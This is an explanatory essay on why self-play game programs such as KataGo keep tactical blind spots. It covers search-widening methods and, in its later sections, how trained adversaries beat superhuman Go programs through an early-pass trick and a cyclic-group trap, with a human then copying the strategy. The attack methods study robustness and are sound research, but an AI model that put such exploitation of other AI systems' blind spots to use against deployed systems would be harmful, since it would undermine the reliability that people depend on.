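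Wu took KataGo's strongest network and continued its training for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 70 percent of the games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that kept the network good at normal play. Of the games from the problem, about one sixth began at its first move. The others began from positions in the variations that human analysts had studied, or in lines that KataGo had preferred during the first few days. The program never received the analysts' best moves or their judgments of who was ahead. He also adjusted the points given to White so that each starting position looked even to KataGo. To win, the program then had to find the best score as well as the winning side.

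During the week, KataGo rediscovered many known variations and repeatedly changed its preferred line. It found the guzumi move, one of the strangest human discoveries, only in the last few days. By the end it had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that humans had found and suggested three new moves in the main line. The best human analysis had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2. Some lines still needed tens of thousands of visits before the program settled on what seemed to be the right move, and some of its evaluations were badly wrong. Volunteers continued the training for months and refined the solution.

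KataGo therefore had the capacity to learn these shapes, but ordinary self-play had failed to teach them. Starting inside the variations also avoided the other two causes. If a game begins just after a surprising move, its result teaches the network about the resulting position, whatever the move's prior and however badly the network first judged the position. But because human analysts had supplied many of the starting positions, the project doesn't show that self-play would have found these ideas alone. Wu left open whether a program trained only from the problem's first position would explore enough or get stuck. His project was a single informal run with no comparison group.

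### Losing a skill the network once had

Training can also remove a skill. In Li and colleagues' Gomoku run, the ordinary program found 5.5 percent of the familiar defences after two rounds of training and none after 40. The test had only 271 positions, so 5.5 percent is about 15 correct answers. The researchers argue that ordinary self-play gives the program little incentive to practise rare forced defences.

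*KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, gives an anecdotal example of something similar. In the position posted there, the highest-rated KataGo network of its size at the time recommended a losing move, relying on a ladder that didn't work, even after more than 500,000 visits. An earlier KataGo network handled the position without difficulty. The user had first noticed the mistake about six months before and waited to see whether further training would correct it. Wu replied that it was "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading" of a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, and that he would see whether it could serve as a training example. This is one user's report of one position, and the two networks came from different stages of the project, so the report doesn't establish how often training causes such regressions.

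Such losses are plausible because these programs train on recent data. KataGo's main run produced about 241 million training positions, but by the end it was training on only the latest 22 million or so. If both players learn to avoid a kind of position, examples of it gradually leave the stored data. Later updates can then change the network's evaluation of such positions without increasing the training loss.

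### Can self-play correct itself?

One can argue, however, that self-play should remove its own weaknesses. If the network overlooks a winning reply, a player that finds it will win games. Those results lower the value of the positions that allow the reply, and the program learns to avoid those positions or defend against it. AlphaZero learned most of its tactics this way, starting from random play, and could hardly have become so strong without some such correction.

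Recent experiments in 9 × 9 Go support a limited version of this argument. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, took a well-trained network that won 69.3 percent of its games against a KataGo network of the same size. They then trained it for 40 more rounds in three ways:

- Ordinary self-play brought it to 70.2 percent, a change within the margin of error.
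- Restarting games from randomly chosen earlier positions, a method introduced by Trudeau and Bowling, left it at 69.2 percent.
- Restarting from positions that the program had misjudged brought it to 78.2 percent.

To find misjudged positions, Tsai and colleagues measure regret, the average squared difference between the search's value for the chosen move and the final result, taken over every turn from a given position to the end of the game. A second network learns to pick out positions with high regret, and the program stores them and repeatedly restarts games from them. In 9 × 9 Go, their average regret fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left. Some of that fall probably needed no learning, since a position could enter the store because of one unlucky game. The higher win rate against KataGo is better evidence that the program corrected real mistakes.

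Self-play can correct mistakes that rarely recur in ordinary games if training returns to them often enough. But regret is high only when a game's result contradicts the program's evaluation, and if both players share a blind spot, their games may never produce such a result.

For example, suppose Black and White use the same network, which judges a surrounded White group to be dead, but White has one move that would save the group and win the game. The network gives that move a very low prior, so White's search doesn't try it and Black's search doesn't guard against it. White plays elsewhere and loses. If the network's value for Black was 0.9, the result of +1 gives a squared error of only 0.01. The policy target for the saving move is zero because White's search never tried it. Both parts of the training loss then strengthen the mistake. An opponent with different blind spots could play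 the saving move and win, producing a game that contradicts the network's judgment, but White shares Black's network and so misses the move.

White may occasionally play the saving move through noise or random choice. If this happens in one of 800 such games and White wins that game, Black's average result from the original position only falls from 1 to 0.9975, so the network's value there hardly changes. The network's value for the position after the saving move can rise much more for White, because the few games that reach it all end in a win for White. If the search visits the move again, it will find a high value. Self-play can escape a shared blind spot this way, and it works best when the win is easy to complete. If White needs a long series of precise moves, as in Igo Hatsuyoron 120, it may start correctly but make a mistake later and lose, and the loss then counts against the saving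 move.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that starts half of its training games from stored positions and explores moves that the original games didn't play. It favours positions where the search substantially changed the network's value estimate. This makes good use of limited computing power, but the program doesn't favour positions that the network and the search misjudge in the same way.

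Varying the opponents might help, since different players could have different blind spots. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of chess players that shared one network but were rewarded for playing differently. The team solved more hard puzzles than a single AlphaZero program. Networks trained from different random starting points also solved more puzzles together, which suggests that some of each network's gaps come from chance in its own training run. However, choosing opponents in more elaborate ways gave no substantial gain over simpler methods such as plain self-play. The researchers suggest this may be because a stronger chess player usually beats a weaker one whatever their styles, so a player learns less from varied opponents. Another possible reason is that the team's players shared one network, and so could have shared some of its blind spots.

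## Do root noise, forced playouts and Gumbel sampling widen the search enough?

Developers of self-play programs have several ways to make the search try moves it would otherwise neglect because the network gives them low priors. Some add randomness to the priors or guarantee a neglected move a few extra visits, and one changes the positions from which games start. These methods bring more moves into the search, but most work only at the root and only during training, and the same network that gave a move its low prior usually still estimates the move's value.

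### Random noise at the root

AlphaZero and KataGo both mix random noise into the root's priors before a training search. In KataGo, Wu used

P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

Here p is the network's prior and η is a random set of probabilities over the legal moves, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.03 on an empty board. Because the parameter is so small, a few moves get almost all of the noise, and these moves change from one search to the next.

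Noise adds 0.07 percentage points on average to a move with a prior of zero, but most moves gain almost nothing and a few gain a lot. With 361 moves, the noise on each move follows a Beta distribution with parameters 0.03 and 10.8. The table shows how often a move gains at least a given amount. The last column applies the first-visit formula above, with c = 1 and D = 0.2, to a move whose prior was zero before the noise was added.

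| Gain in prior, at least | Share of searches | About one search in | Visits needed for a first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 7.7% | 13 | 40,000 |
| 0.7 points | 2.8% | 36 | 800 |
| 1.25 points | 1.6% | 62 | 260 |
| 5 points | 0.1% | 1,000 | 16 |

If root noise raises a move's prior by 1.25 percentage points, the move will get a first visit within AlphaZero's 800 simulations. A given move gets a boost that large in about one search in 62. That is often enough for positions that arise frequently in training, because the chance of at least one such boost passes 50 percent after 43 searches. If a position arises only a few times, the noise will probably miss the move that matters.

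Two features of KataGo change these odds in opposite directions. Its training games used a full search on only a quarter of the turns, with 600 visits at first and 1,000 later. The other turns used fast searches of 100 to 200 visits, with the noise switched off so that the program played as strongly as possible. But KataGo also drops its penalty for untried moves at the root whenever the noise is on, so D is close to zero and a move with a prior of 0.1 percent can get a first visit within about 1,000 visits.

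Noise also does harm, because most of the moves it promotes are bad. Trudeau and Bowling point out that it weakens the moves played in training and distorts the policy targets, which slows learning. They add that AlphaZero therefore has to keep its randomness modest.

Root noise does little for a line that needs two unlikely moves in a row. The second move lies deeper in the tree, where the priors are unchanged, so the first still looks like a mistake. To find the line, the program would have to get noise on the first move in one search, play that move despite its low value, and then get noise on the second move in a later search. Both moves would get the needed gain of 1.25 points about once in 3,800 tries, without counting the chance that the program plays the first move.

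### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

Even if noise leads to a first visit, a bad first evaluation can end the search's interest in a good move. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that has at least one visit a minimum number of visits,

√(k · P · N)

where P is the move's prior after noise, N is the number of root visits so far and k is 2. If a move has fewer visits than this, the program visits it next, whatever its PUCT score. With a prior of 1 percent and 800 root visits, the minimum is √16 = 4. It grows with the square root of N, so a bad move's share of the search shrinks from 0.5 percent at 800 visits to 0.05 percent at 80,000.

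The rule makes a large difference in the earlier example, in which a move worth 0.6 had a prior of 1 percent, the network first evaluated it at 0.0, and the leader was worth 0.5. Under PUCT alone, the move got its second visit only after about 10,400 root visits. Suppose each forced visit reaches one step further and returns 0.6. After five visits the move averages 0.48, and its score overtakes the leader's at roughly 1,000 root visits. KataGo's full searches are about that long, so the rule could be just enough for the search to find this move. If the network also misjudges the positions one step further on, the forced visits return low values too and don't help.

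Forced visits would normally end up in the policy target and teach the network to play bad moves. Policy target pruning removes them. After the search, the program subtracts up to the forced number of visits from every move except the most visited one, stopping before a move's PUCT score would reach that of the most visited move. It also drops any move left with a single visit. A bad move that was searched only because of noise therefore disappears from the target, while a move whose PUCT score justified its visits keeps most of them.

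Wu wanted to separate the breadth of the search from the network's training target. In his informal tests, other selection formulas could make a program stronger in matches yet still disrupt its training if raw visit counts were the target. But pruning depends on how accurately the search evaluates moves. If the network undervalues a good move favored by the root noise, the move's four forced visits would give it a target of 0.5 percent without pruning. Pruning reduces that to zero, and training then lowers the move's prior further.

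Wu trained KataGo for about two days with and without the pair of techniques. The full program reached 1,329 Elo and the version without them reached 1,276, a gap equivalent to winning about 58 percent of games. The techniques cut the training time needed to reach 1,276 by a factor of about 1.25. Each of the other five changes Wu tested had a larger effect. The largest gains came from extra training targets for the score and for who owns each point (a factor of 1.65) and from pooling information from the whole board (1.60). Forced playouts had little effect early in the run and more later, and Wu suspected that their value would keep growing. He didn't test the two techniques separately. He also measured ordinary playing strength, so the result doesn't show whether the techniques removed any blind spots.

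### Gumbel sampling

PUCT comes from a line of methods designed to limit the total loss over every pull of a slot machine. At the root of a search, visiting a bad move wastes only computing time, because only the move finally played affects the game. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces AlphaZero's root selection with a method chosen only to make the final choice as good as possible.

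Gumbel AlphaZero first samples m moves from the prior without replacement. To do this, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each legal move, computes the Gumbel value g(a) = −ln(−ln u), and adds the logarithm of the move's prior probability. It keeps the m moves with the highest totals. The move with the highest total is an exact random draw from the prior.

Suppose four moves have priors of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, and the search samples m = 2 of them. The 1 percent move is drawn first in 1 percent of searches and second in about 9.1 percent, nearly always after the 90 percent move, so the sample includes it in about 10.1 percent of searches. A program that took the two moves with the highest priors would never include it.

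Moves with tiny priors benefit more from Gumbel sampling. If one move has a prior of 90 percent and the other 361 share the rest equally, each of those has a prior of 0.028 percent. PUCT with c = 1 and D = 0.2 would need about 520,000 visits to try one of them. Gumbel sampling with m = 16 includes a given one in 4 percent of searches, even short ones. Real priors are less even, and alternatives with higher priors take many of the places, so a badly neglected move is sampled less often.

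The program then shares its visits by sequential halving. It gives every sampled move the same number of visits, discards the worse half, and repeats with the survivors. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* illustrates this with 200 visits and 16 moves, and *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical engineering, gives the schedule for the same numbers:

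| Round | Moves left | Visits to each | Visits in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 56 |

To decide which moves to discard, the program compares

g(a) + ln p(a) + (50 + N_max) · q(a)

where q(a) is the move's average value and N_max is the visit count of the most visited move. After the first round the multiplier on q is 53, so a difference of 0.1 in value outweighs a 200-fold difference in priors. The prior therefore matters mostly for entering the sample. After that, the value estimate decides, and a neglected move has only three visits to make its case before the first cut.

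Three visits may be too few. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) notes that sequential halving's near-optimality guarantee assumes stationary returns, meaning that each option's payoffs follow the same distribution throughout. Tree search violates this assumption because a move's average can change a great deal once the search looks past the first few replies.

### The improvement guarantee

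Danihelka and colleagues prove that their method yields a policy improvement if q(a) is the true value of each move. The move the search finally selects then has an expected value at least as high as that of a move drawn from the prior.

The proof is short if one visit to each sampled move gives its exact value. The default is the move with the highest g(a) + ln p(a), which by the property above is a random draw from the prior. The search adds a term that grows with q and picks the new maximum. If that is a different move, its g(a) + ln p(a) was lower than the default's, so its q must be at least as high. The selected move is therefore never worse than the default, so it is also at least as good on average.

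AlphaZero has no such guarantee unless its search visits every root move. In the paper's counterexample, three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from the prior earns 0.2 on average. A two-visit search that tries the two most likely moves and plays the better one earns 0, which is worse than not searching. Gumbel sampling with two visits includes the third move 49 percent of the time and plays it in nearly all of those cases, so it earns about 0.49 on average.

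The guarantee holds only if the values are accurate. Suppose the network evaluates the third move at −0.5 although it is really worth 1. Gumbel sampling still includes it 49 percent of the time, but the search now rejects it and almost always plays one of the worthless moves. The average falls to about 0, below the 0.2 that the prior earned without any search. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which extends the method to continuous actions, also lists "reliable value estimates and correct backups" among its assumptions. Even when the values are accurate, the guarantee is only that the search will do no worse than the prior, not that it will find the best move.

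### A target for moves the search never tried

Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the network's policy training target. When the target is based on visit counts, an unvisited move gets a probability of zero. Danihelka and colleagues instead assign each unvisited move the policy's average value, which they estimate with the help of the network. They then build the target from the priors and the values of all moves, visited or not.

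In the two-move example from the previous section, the better move's prior started at 0.5 percent and halved each round because the search never reached the move. Under the new target, the prior would stay at about 0.5 percent, since the only visited move sets the average. The prior can still shrink when the search also visits weaker moves. If they pull the average 0.01 below the leader's value, and the leader has the 49 visits that a finalist gets in the schedule above, the unvisited move's probability relative to the leader's falls to about 37 percent of what it was. The sampling step partly offsets this, because the move may enter the sample in a later search.

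Danihelka and colleagues found that Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero matched the state of the art in Go, chess and Atari games, and clearly beat earlier methods when the search was short, with as few as two visits per move. They say AlphaZero already works well with many visits, so the method mainly helps programs that can run only a short search.

*MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023; not the Wu who wrote KataGo) found that the timing of search during training also matters. Its version of Gumbel training kept the total number of visits fixed but moved most of them to the later rounds. With an average of 16 visits per move over 300 rounds, the first 178 rounds used 2 visits per move and the last ten used 200. The resulting programs were significantly stronger in 9 × 9 Go and Othello than those trained with a constant 16. In the previous section's example, however, extra search helped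 most in early rounds, before a neglected prior had shrunk. The two results are compatible if Gumbel's target keeps the priors of unvisited moves from shrinking during the early rounds, but playing strength can't show whether it does.

### Starting games from other positions

The methods so far change which moves a search tries in a given position, while Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit changes which positions it searches. Each self-play game starts, with a set probability, from a position drawn uniformly at random from an archive, and otherwise from the normal opening. As in AlphaZero, the first few moves of every game are partly random, but because games can start throughout the game tree, this randomness also adds variety to late-game positions.

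The experiments used two kinds of archive, one of positions that occurred in earlier games and one of positions that the search examined, including many that no game reached. Each kind had one version that approximated the whole history and another that kept only recent positions.

The archive of searched positions can correct a wrong value estimate directly. If noise leads the search to visit a neglected move even once, the resulting position can enter the archive. A later game may then start there, and the result of that game becomes a value target for a position the network misjudged. Forced visits and Gumbel sampling don't do this, because they only collect more of the network's own estimates unless the search reaches the end of the game.

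In practice, any one position is unlikely to be selected, because a 60-move game with 800 visits per move could add as many as 48,000 positions to the archive. Uniform sampling also favours positions that appear repeatedly, since the archive may hold several copies of them, and these tend to be positions the program has already learned well.

Go-Exploit learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, and faster than a version that varied its starting positions as KataGo does. Part of the gain came from shorter games, which give more independent results for training the value estimate. Go-Exploit may help less once a program is strong. It did not improve the well-trained network in Tsai and colleagues' experiment, whereas restarts from misjudged positions did. Random variety therefore seems better at speeding up ordinary learning than at finding the remaining errors.

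### Widening the search deeper in the tree

Root methods don't widen the search of the opponent's replies. Below the root, the usual search takes its priors from its own network, so it favors the replies that the network itself would play. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) replaced these priors at the opponent's turns with the actual opponent's moves, or with a learned prediction of them. In Connect Four, programs trained this way were significantly stronger against fixed opponents than programs trained with the standard method for the same computing time. The values found by the search can still overrule the opponent model, so the program can still prepare for better replies. But the approach needs examples of the opponent's play, so it can't model an opponent the program has never met.

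*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) widens the search throughout the tree and at play time. A standard search is deterministic, so copies run in parallel build nearly the same tree. The method instead samples many paths at once from move probabilities that it flattens by raising them to the power 1/1.5 and rescaling. A move that the search currently gives 0.1 percent gets about 1 percent after flattening. If 64 paths pass through the position at once, the chance that at least one of them tries the move rises from 6 percent to 47 percent. The method then weights each path to correct for the flattening, so the average still reflects the search's unflattened policy.

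With the same networks, this search played better than two common parallel methods, or about as well, across games that included chess and both 9 × 9 and 19 × 19 Go. In training, searching four parallel paths led to faster learning per game position than Gumbel search with one path, but it took four times as much work. When the four-path program produced only a quarter as many training examples, it performed about the same as the Gumbel baseline, so in that test the extra breadth gave no net benefit for the same amount of search work.

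The same group revised the rule that turns search results into a new policy. In Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, the new probability of a move is proportional to

p(a) · exp(A(a) / h(a))

where A(a) is the move's estimated advantage, meaning how much better its value is than the policy's average, and h(a) grows with the uncertainty of that estimate. Gumbel AlphaZero uses one h for all moves in a position, based on the most visited move. The new rule uses each move's own visit count, so a move with one bad evaluation loses less probability than a move with a hundred. That should help a good move survive an unlucky first visit. The same caution applies in the other direction, since a move that looks excellent after one visit also gains less, and the researchers can't predict whether the rule makes a program explore more or less overall.

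In 9 × 9 Go, with 64 visits per move and five training runs per program, the rule beat the Gumbel AlphaZero baseline by 108 Elo points, which means winning about 65 percent of games. Adding a network output that estimates the value of every move before the search visits it raised the lead to 277 points, or about 83 percent of games. The same output made the baseline weaker. In a second test, where all the programs shared one network, the new rule combined with the extra output was the strongest at every search length in both 9 × 9 Go and chess. Standard PUCT was the weakest in almost every comparison.

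The extra output gives each untried move its own estimated value, replacing the single value the search would otherwise assume for all of them. A high estimate for an unlikely move can shorten the long wait that the first-visit formula describes. But the output belongs to the same network and learns mostly from values that the search produced. For moves the search didn't visit, it learns from the network's evaluation of the next position. It can therefore repeat the network's mistakes as easily as correct them.

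The new rule also assumes that errors in the value estimates are random and cancel on average. In small grid problems built to match this assumption, its advantage over other rules grew as the errors grew. With systematic errors, it was still the best rule, but its lead was smaller and no longer grew with the errors. A blind spot is a systematic error, so the reported Elo gains probably overstate how much the rule would help with blind spots.

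### More visits to a misjudged move

KataGo used noise, forced playouts and pruning only in training. In a match it relies on the network's learned priors, and PUCT delays visiting a move whose prior is still 0.01 percent after training. Adding noise in matches would not solve this, because it would use visits on bad moves in every ordinary position to help in a rare one. Particle search, by contrast, can widen every level of the tree during play and seems to gain strength from it, but its published tests measured strength against other programs in normal games.

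The value estimate limits all of these methods. A few extra visits can overcome a low prior or a single bad evaluation. But if the network also undervalues the positions that follow a move, extra visits return the same low value, and pruning or the Gumbel target then trains the network to keep giving the move a low prior. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* makes a similar point, that a policy that improves according to approximate values may not improve in the real game.

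KataGo is the clearest case of these methods falling short. It trained with root noise, forced playouts and many varied starting positions, but kept a blind spot for cyclic groups that much weaker players could exploit. Its training covered hundreds of millions of positions, so the methods had many chances to promote the right moves. They could correct the network only if positions with cyclic groups arose in training and either the search or the rest of the game showed that the network had misjudged them.

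## How did a weak player learn to beat superhuman Go programs?

Go players had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weakness with cyclic groups before 2022. That year they trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary has a much smaller network than KataGo and loses to beginners. Yet it won all 1,048 test games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, and it won most games even when KataGo used far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

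### Earlier attacks on frozen opponents

In self-play, both players have the same blind spots. An opponent trained separately against a fixed copy of a program may not share them, and it wins more often if it steers games into positions the program misjudges.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated humanoid robots to exploit a fixed opponent. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The researchers froze the network of a runner that had trained for at least 680 million steps, then trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner failed to cross the line in 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent against an ordinary blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner's network, the runner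 won 99 percent of games, so the blocker had been winning through its effect on the network rather than by getting in the way. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of games.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to Go and chess in *Approximate Exploitability*. They wanted to measure a program's exploitability, which is how far its results fall below those of optimal play when it faces the opponent that does best against it. Finding that opponent exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible in Go, so they trained an approximation using a search that drew the program's replies from the program's own policy prior.

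In Go, this method beat a replica of AlphaZero by exploiting the way games end. The attacker played until the board was nearly full, and then both players passed in a position that AlphaZero had lost. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so the search didn't consider it until the end of the game. The network then wrongly valued passing at 1.0, a certain win. In one case more search lowered this value to 0.23, but passing already had so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the method won 90 percent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent against AlphaZero with 800 visits.

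In chess, the method beat only an early version of the replica. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never won against the later versions, so it had no successes to learn from. Wang and colleagues had to solve the same problem to attack KataGo.

### What the attacker may do

During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. It can also submit any position to the victim's network and read the output, but it can't see the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this access. The victim doesn't learn during the attack, just as a released program's network usually stays fixed.

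No program plays Go perfectly, so KataGo was certain to have weaknesses. An attacker with enough computing power could also beat it by training a stronger program or searching for longer. Wang and colleagues didn't want to count that as an attack, so they tracked how much computation the adversary used as well as its win rate. They also looked for non-transitivity, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some other player, and that player beats the adversary.

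### Training the adversary

The adversary trains like AlphaZero, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself, a method called victim-play. It learns only from positions where it is about to move, because learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

When the adversary searches, it uses PUCT as usual on its own turns, but on KataGo's turns it draws a move at random from KataGo's policy prior.

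Suppose the adversary is considering a trap that KataGo can escape with only one reply, to which KataGo's network gives a prior of 2 percent. The trap is worth +1 to the adversary if it works and −1 if it fails, so the modified search values it at about 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. An ordinary search would choose KataGo's reply with PUCT. Once it found the escape, it would send most of its remaining visits there, and the trap's value would fall towards −1. The modified search therefore looks for moves that only work against a flawed opponent, which an ordinary search rejects.

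Drawing KataGo's moves from its policy prior accurately models KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search, which may find the escape. The researchers also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search. If the adversary uses 600 visits per move and KataGo uses 4,096, each of the adversary's moves would take about 2.5 million visits. The researchers therefore mostly drew moves from the prior, even against victims that searched.

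The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's strongest network at the time, and takes about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate. Its parameters started random because the attacker couldn't copy KataGo's. Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a generally stronger Go player.

A random network almost always loses to KataGo, so the researchers trained the adversary against increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, and the adversary started against an early one. Whenever its win rate passed 50 percent, it moved on to a later network. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased the victim's search. The win rate needed to advance rose to 75 percent once the victim began to search. The longest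 curriculum had 28 stages and ended at 131,072 visits per move.

### Tricking KataGo into passing

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner of the board, let KataGo take the rest, and scattered a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game.

Computer Go usually uses the Tromp–Taylor scoring rules, under which a player gets points for an empty region only if it borders that player's stones alone. The adversary's scattered stones touched KataGo's empty regions, so neither player scored those regions. No KataGo stones touched the empty points in the adversary's corner, so the adversary scored them all. KataGo's version of the rules first removes stones that are certain to die even if their owner keeps playing, but it left the adversary's stones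 on the board because they could have survived if KataGo had stopped defending its area.

In 247 of 250 games the researchers examined, KataGo without search passed and lost. After its final move, its network gave it a win probability above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo and won 1,047 of 1,048 games overall.

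Even an untrained opponent could sometimes exploit this weakness. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose legal moves at random and passed when passing would win. But the trained adversary stopped winning once KataGo's strongest network had 32 or more visits per move. *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the non-profit research organisation behind much of this work, puts the attack's practical limit at around 8 visits. The adversary won 88 percent of games at that level, but only by simulating KataGo's search exactly.

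*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and that KataGo had won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was using. Its network receives the rules as an input, it trained on these rules at least as often as on any other set, and the researchers had turned off the options that make it pass early for the convenience of human opponents. This shows that KataGo made a mistake, but the mistake was about when to stop playing, and a small search was enough to prevent it. It is therefore only weak evidence of a flaw in how KataGo reads the board.

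### A rule against early passing

The researchers blocked this attack with a hard-coded rule. KataGo may not play inside territory that it would keep even if it never played another stone, because it could fill in its own liberties there and lose safe stones. It may pass only when it has no legal moves outside that territory. The rule made KataGo slightly weaker at most. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move. The first adversary lost every game against the patched version.

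But the rule created a new weakness. In a seki, two groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones, so both players should leave the area alone. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to play, loses its stones in the seki, and loses by 25.5 points. One of the researchers' adversaries learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

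### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo, and it found a way to win that doesn't depend on passing. It builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones, called a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole group.

For much of the game, KataGo can usually escape by capturing some of the stones around the ring or connecting the ring to another of its groups. It loses because it plays elsewhere while the adversary closes in.

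FAR AI's *Game analysis* goes through a typical game, with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player on the research team. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary plays White.

- **By move 9**, the adversary has played several poor moves, and KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90 percent. Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage here.
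- **At move 20**, the adversary starts the inner group, in a shape that players would normally consider dead. In the rest of the board it plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often doesn't respond to the adversary's moves there.
- **At move 74**, the adversary starts using its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's group in the upper left, which now loops around and connects only to itself. The encirclement takes more than 100 moves.
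- **At move 189**, the adversary closes the trap. Until then, KataGo had simple moves that would have saved the ring and won the game by a wide margin, and Pelrine thinks that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found them.

The game lasted another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's evaluation often stays wrong until just before the capture. In another game, with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo put its chance of winning at 91 percent at move 248 and below 1 percent at move 250. The estimate was back above 99 percent by move 254, fell below 1 percent at move 266, returned to 99 percent at move 268, and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

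### How the attack developed during training

Pelrine examined games from different stages of the adversary's training and found that its early wins came from a variety of captures, with no consistent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly trapping large groups that had few liberties by surrounding them with single stones that KataGo could have captured immediately. Some of these groups were rings, but most weren't, and this method almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Trapping rings became its main method after about 270 million steps, but it didn't win consistently against KataGo with 4,096 visits until nearly 500 million.

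The weakest KataGo network in the tests became harder to beat as the adversary improved. Pelrine attributes this to the network playing many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the threatened group. Stronger networks tended to take more points elsewhere. Avoiding unnecessary moves therefore makes a strong network easier to trap if it also misjudges the group.

By the end of training, the adversary had won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and all 1,000 against the original without search. Its training used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's but less than 2 percent as many games, because many of its games were against victims that ran long searches, which take more computation. Because the attack needs space, the adversary set up rings and won only on boards of 12 × 12 or larger.

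Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost, in all of which it had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, although its moves also looked like ordinary ways of finishing a game it was winning. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but gave KataGo time to save it. Some of these mistakes came from using the version of the adversary's search that used less compute, which modelled KataGo as playing without search and therefore missing the defence. With the full simulation of KataGo's search, the adversary found the right move in those cases.

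### Beating KataGo without playing good Go

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the final adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In a month of public play on the KGS Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet it won every game against KataGo's network without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

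These results are non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings can't describe them, because Elo gives each player one number and predicts every result from the difference between two players' numbers. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that non-transitivity fades in real games like Go as players improve, which would suggest that a program as strong as KataGo should rarely lose to much weaker ones.

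The adversary may have lost to humans partly because its search still predicted their replies with KataGo's network, so those losses may be weaker evidence that it plays badly. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the adversary's skill also carries over poorly to some other KataGo networks. They didn't test this directly, but the adversary's moves support their view. It gives up most of the board to capture one group, so a human who defends that group in time is left far ahead.

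### Other programs and human players

The researchers tested the adversary on two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, without any further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be about 3 to 12 percent and 1 to 8 percent. Gleave and colleagues argue that even these modest rates matter, because the best human players would struggle to win 1 percent of games against such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, since its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

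Pelrine did much better by hand. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur ranking, far too weak to beat these programs in normal play. He studied the adversary's games, learned the strategy, and played without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo program run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot then available on the server. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move.

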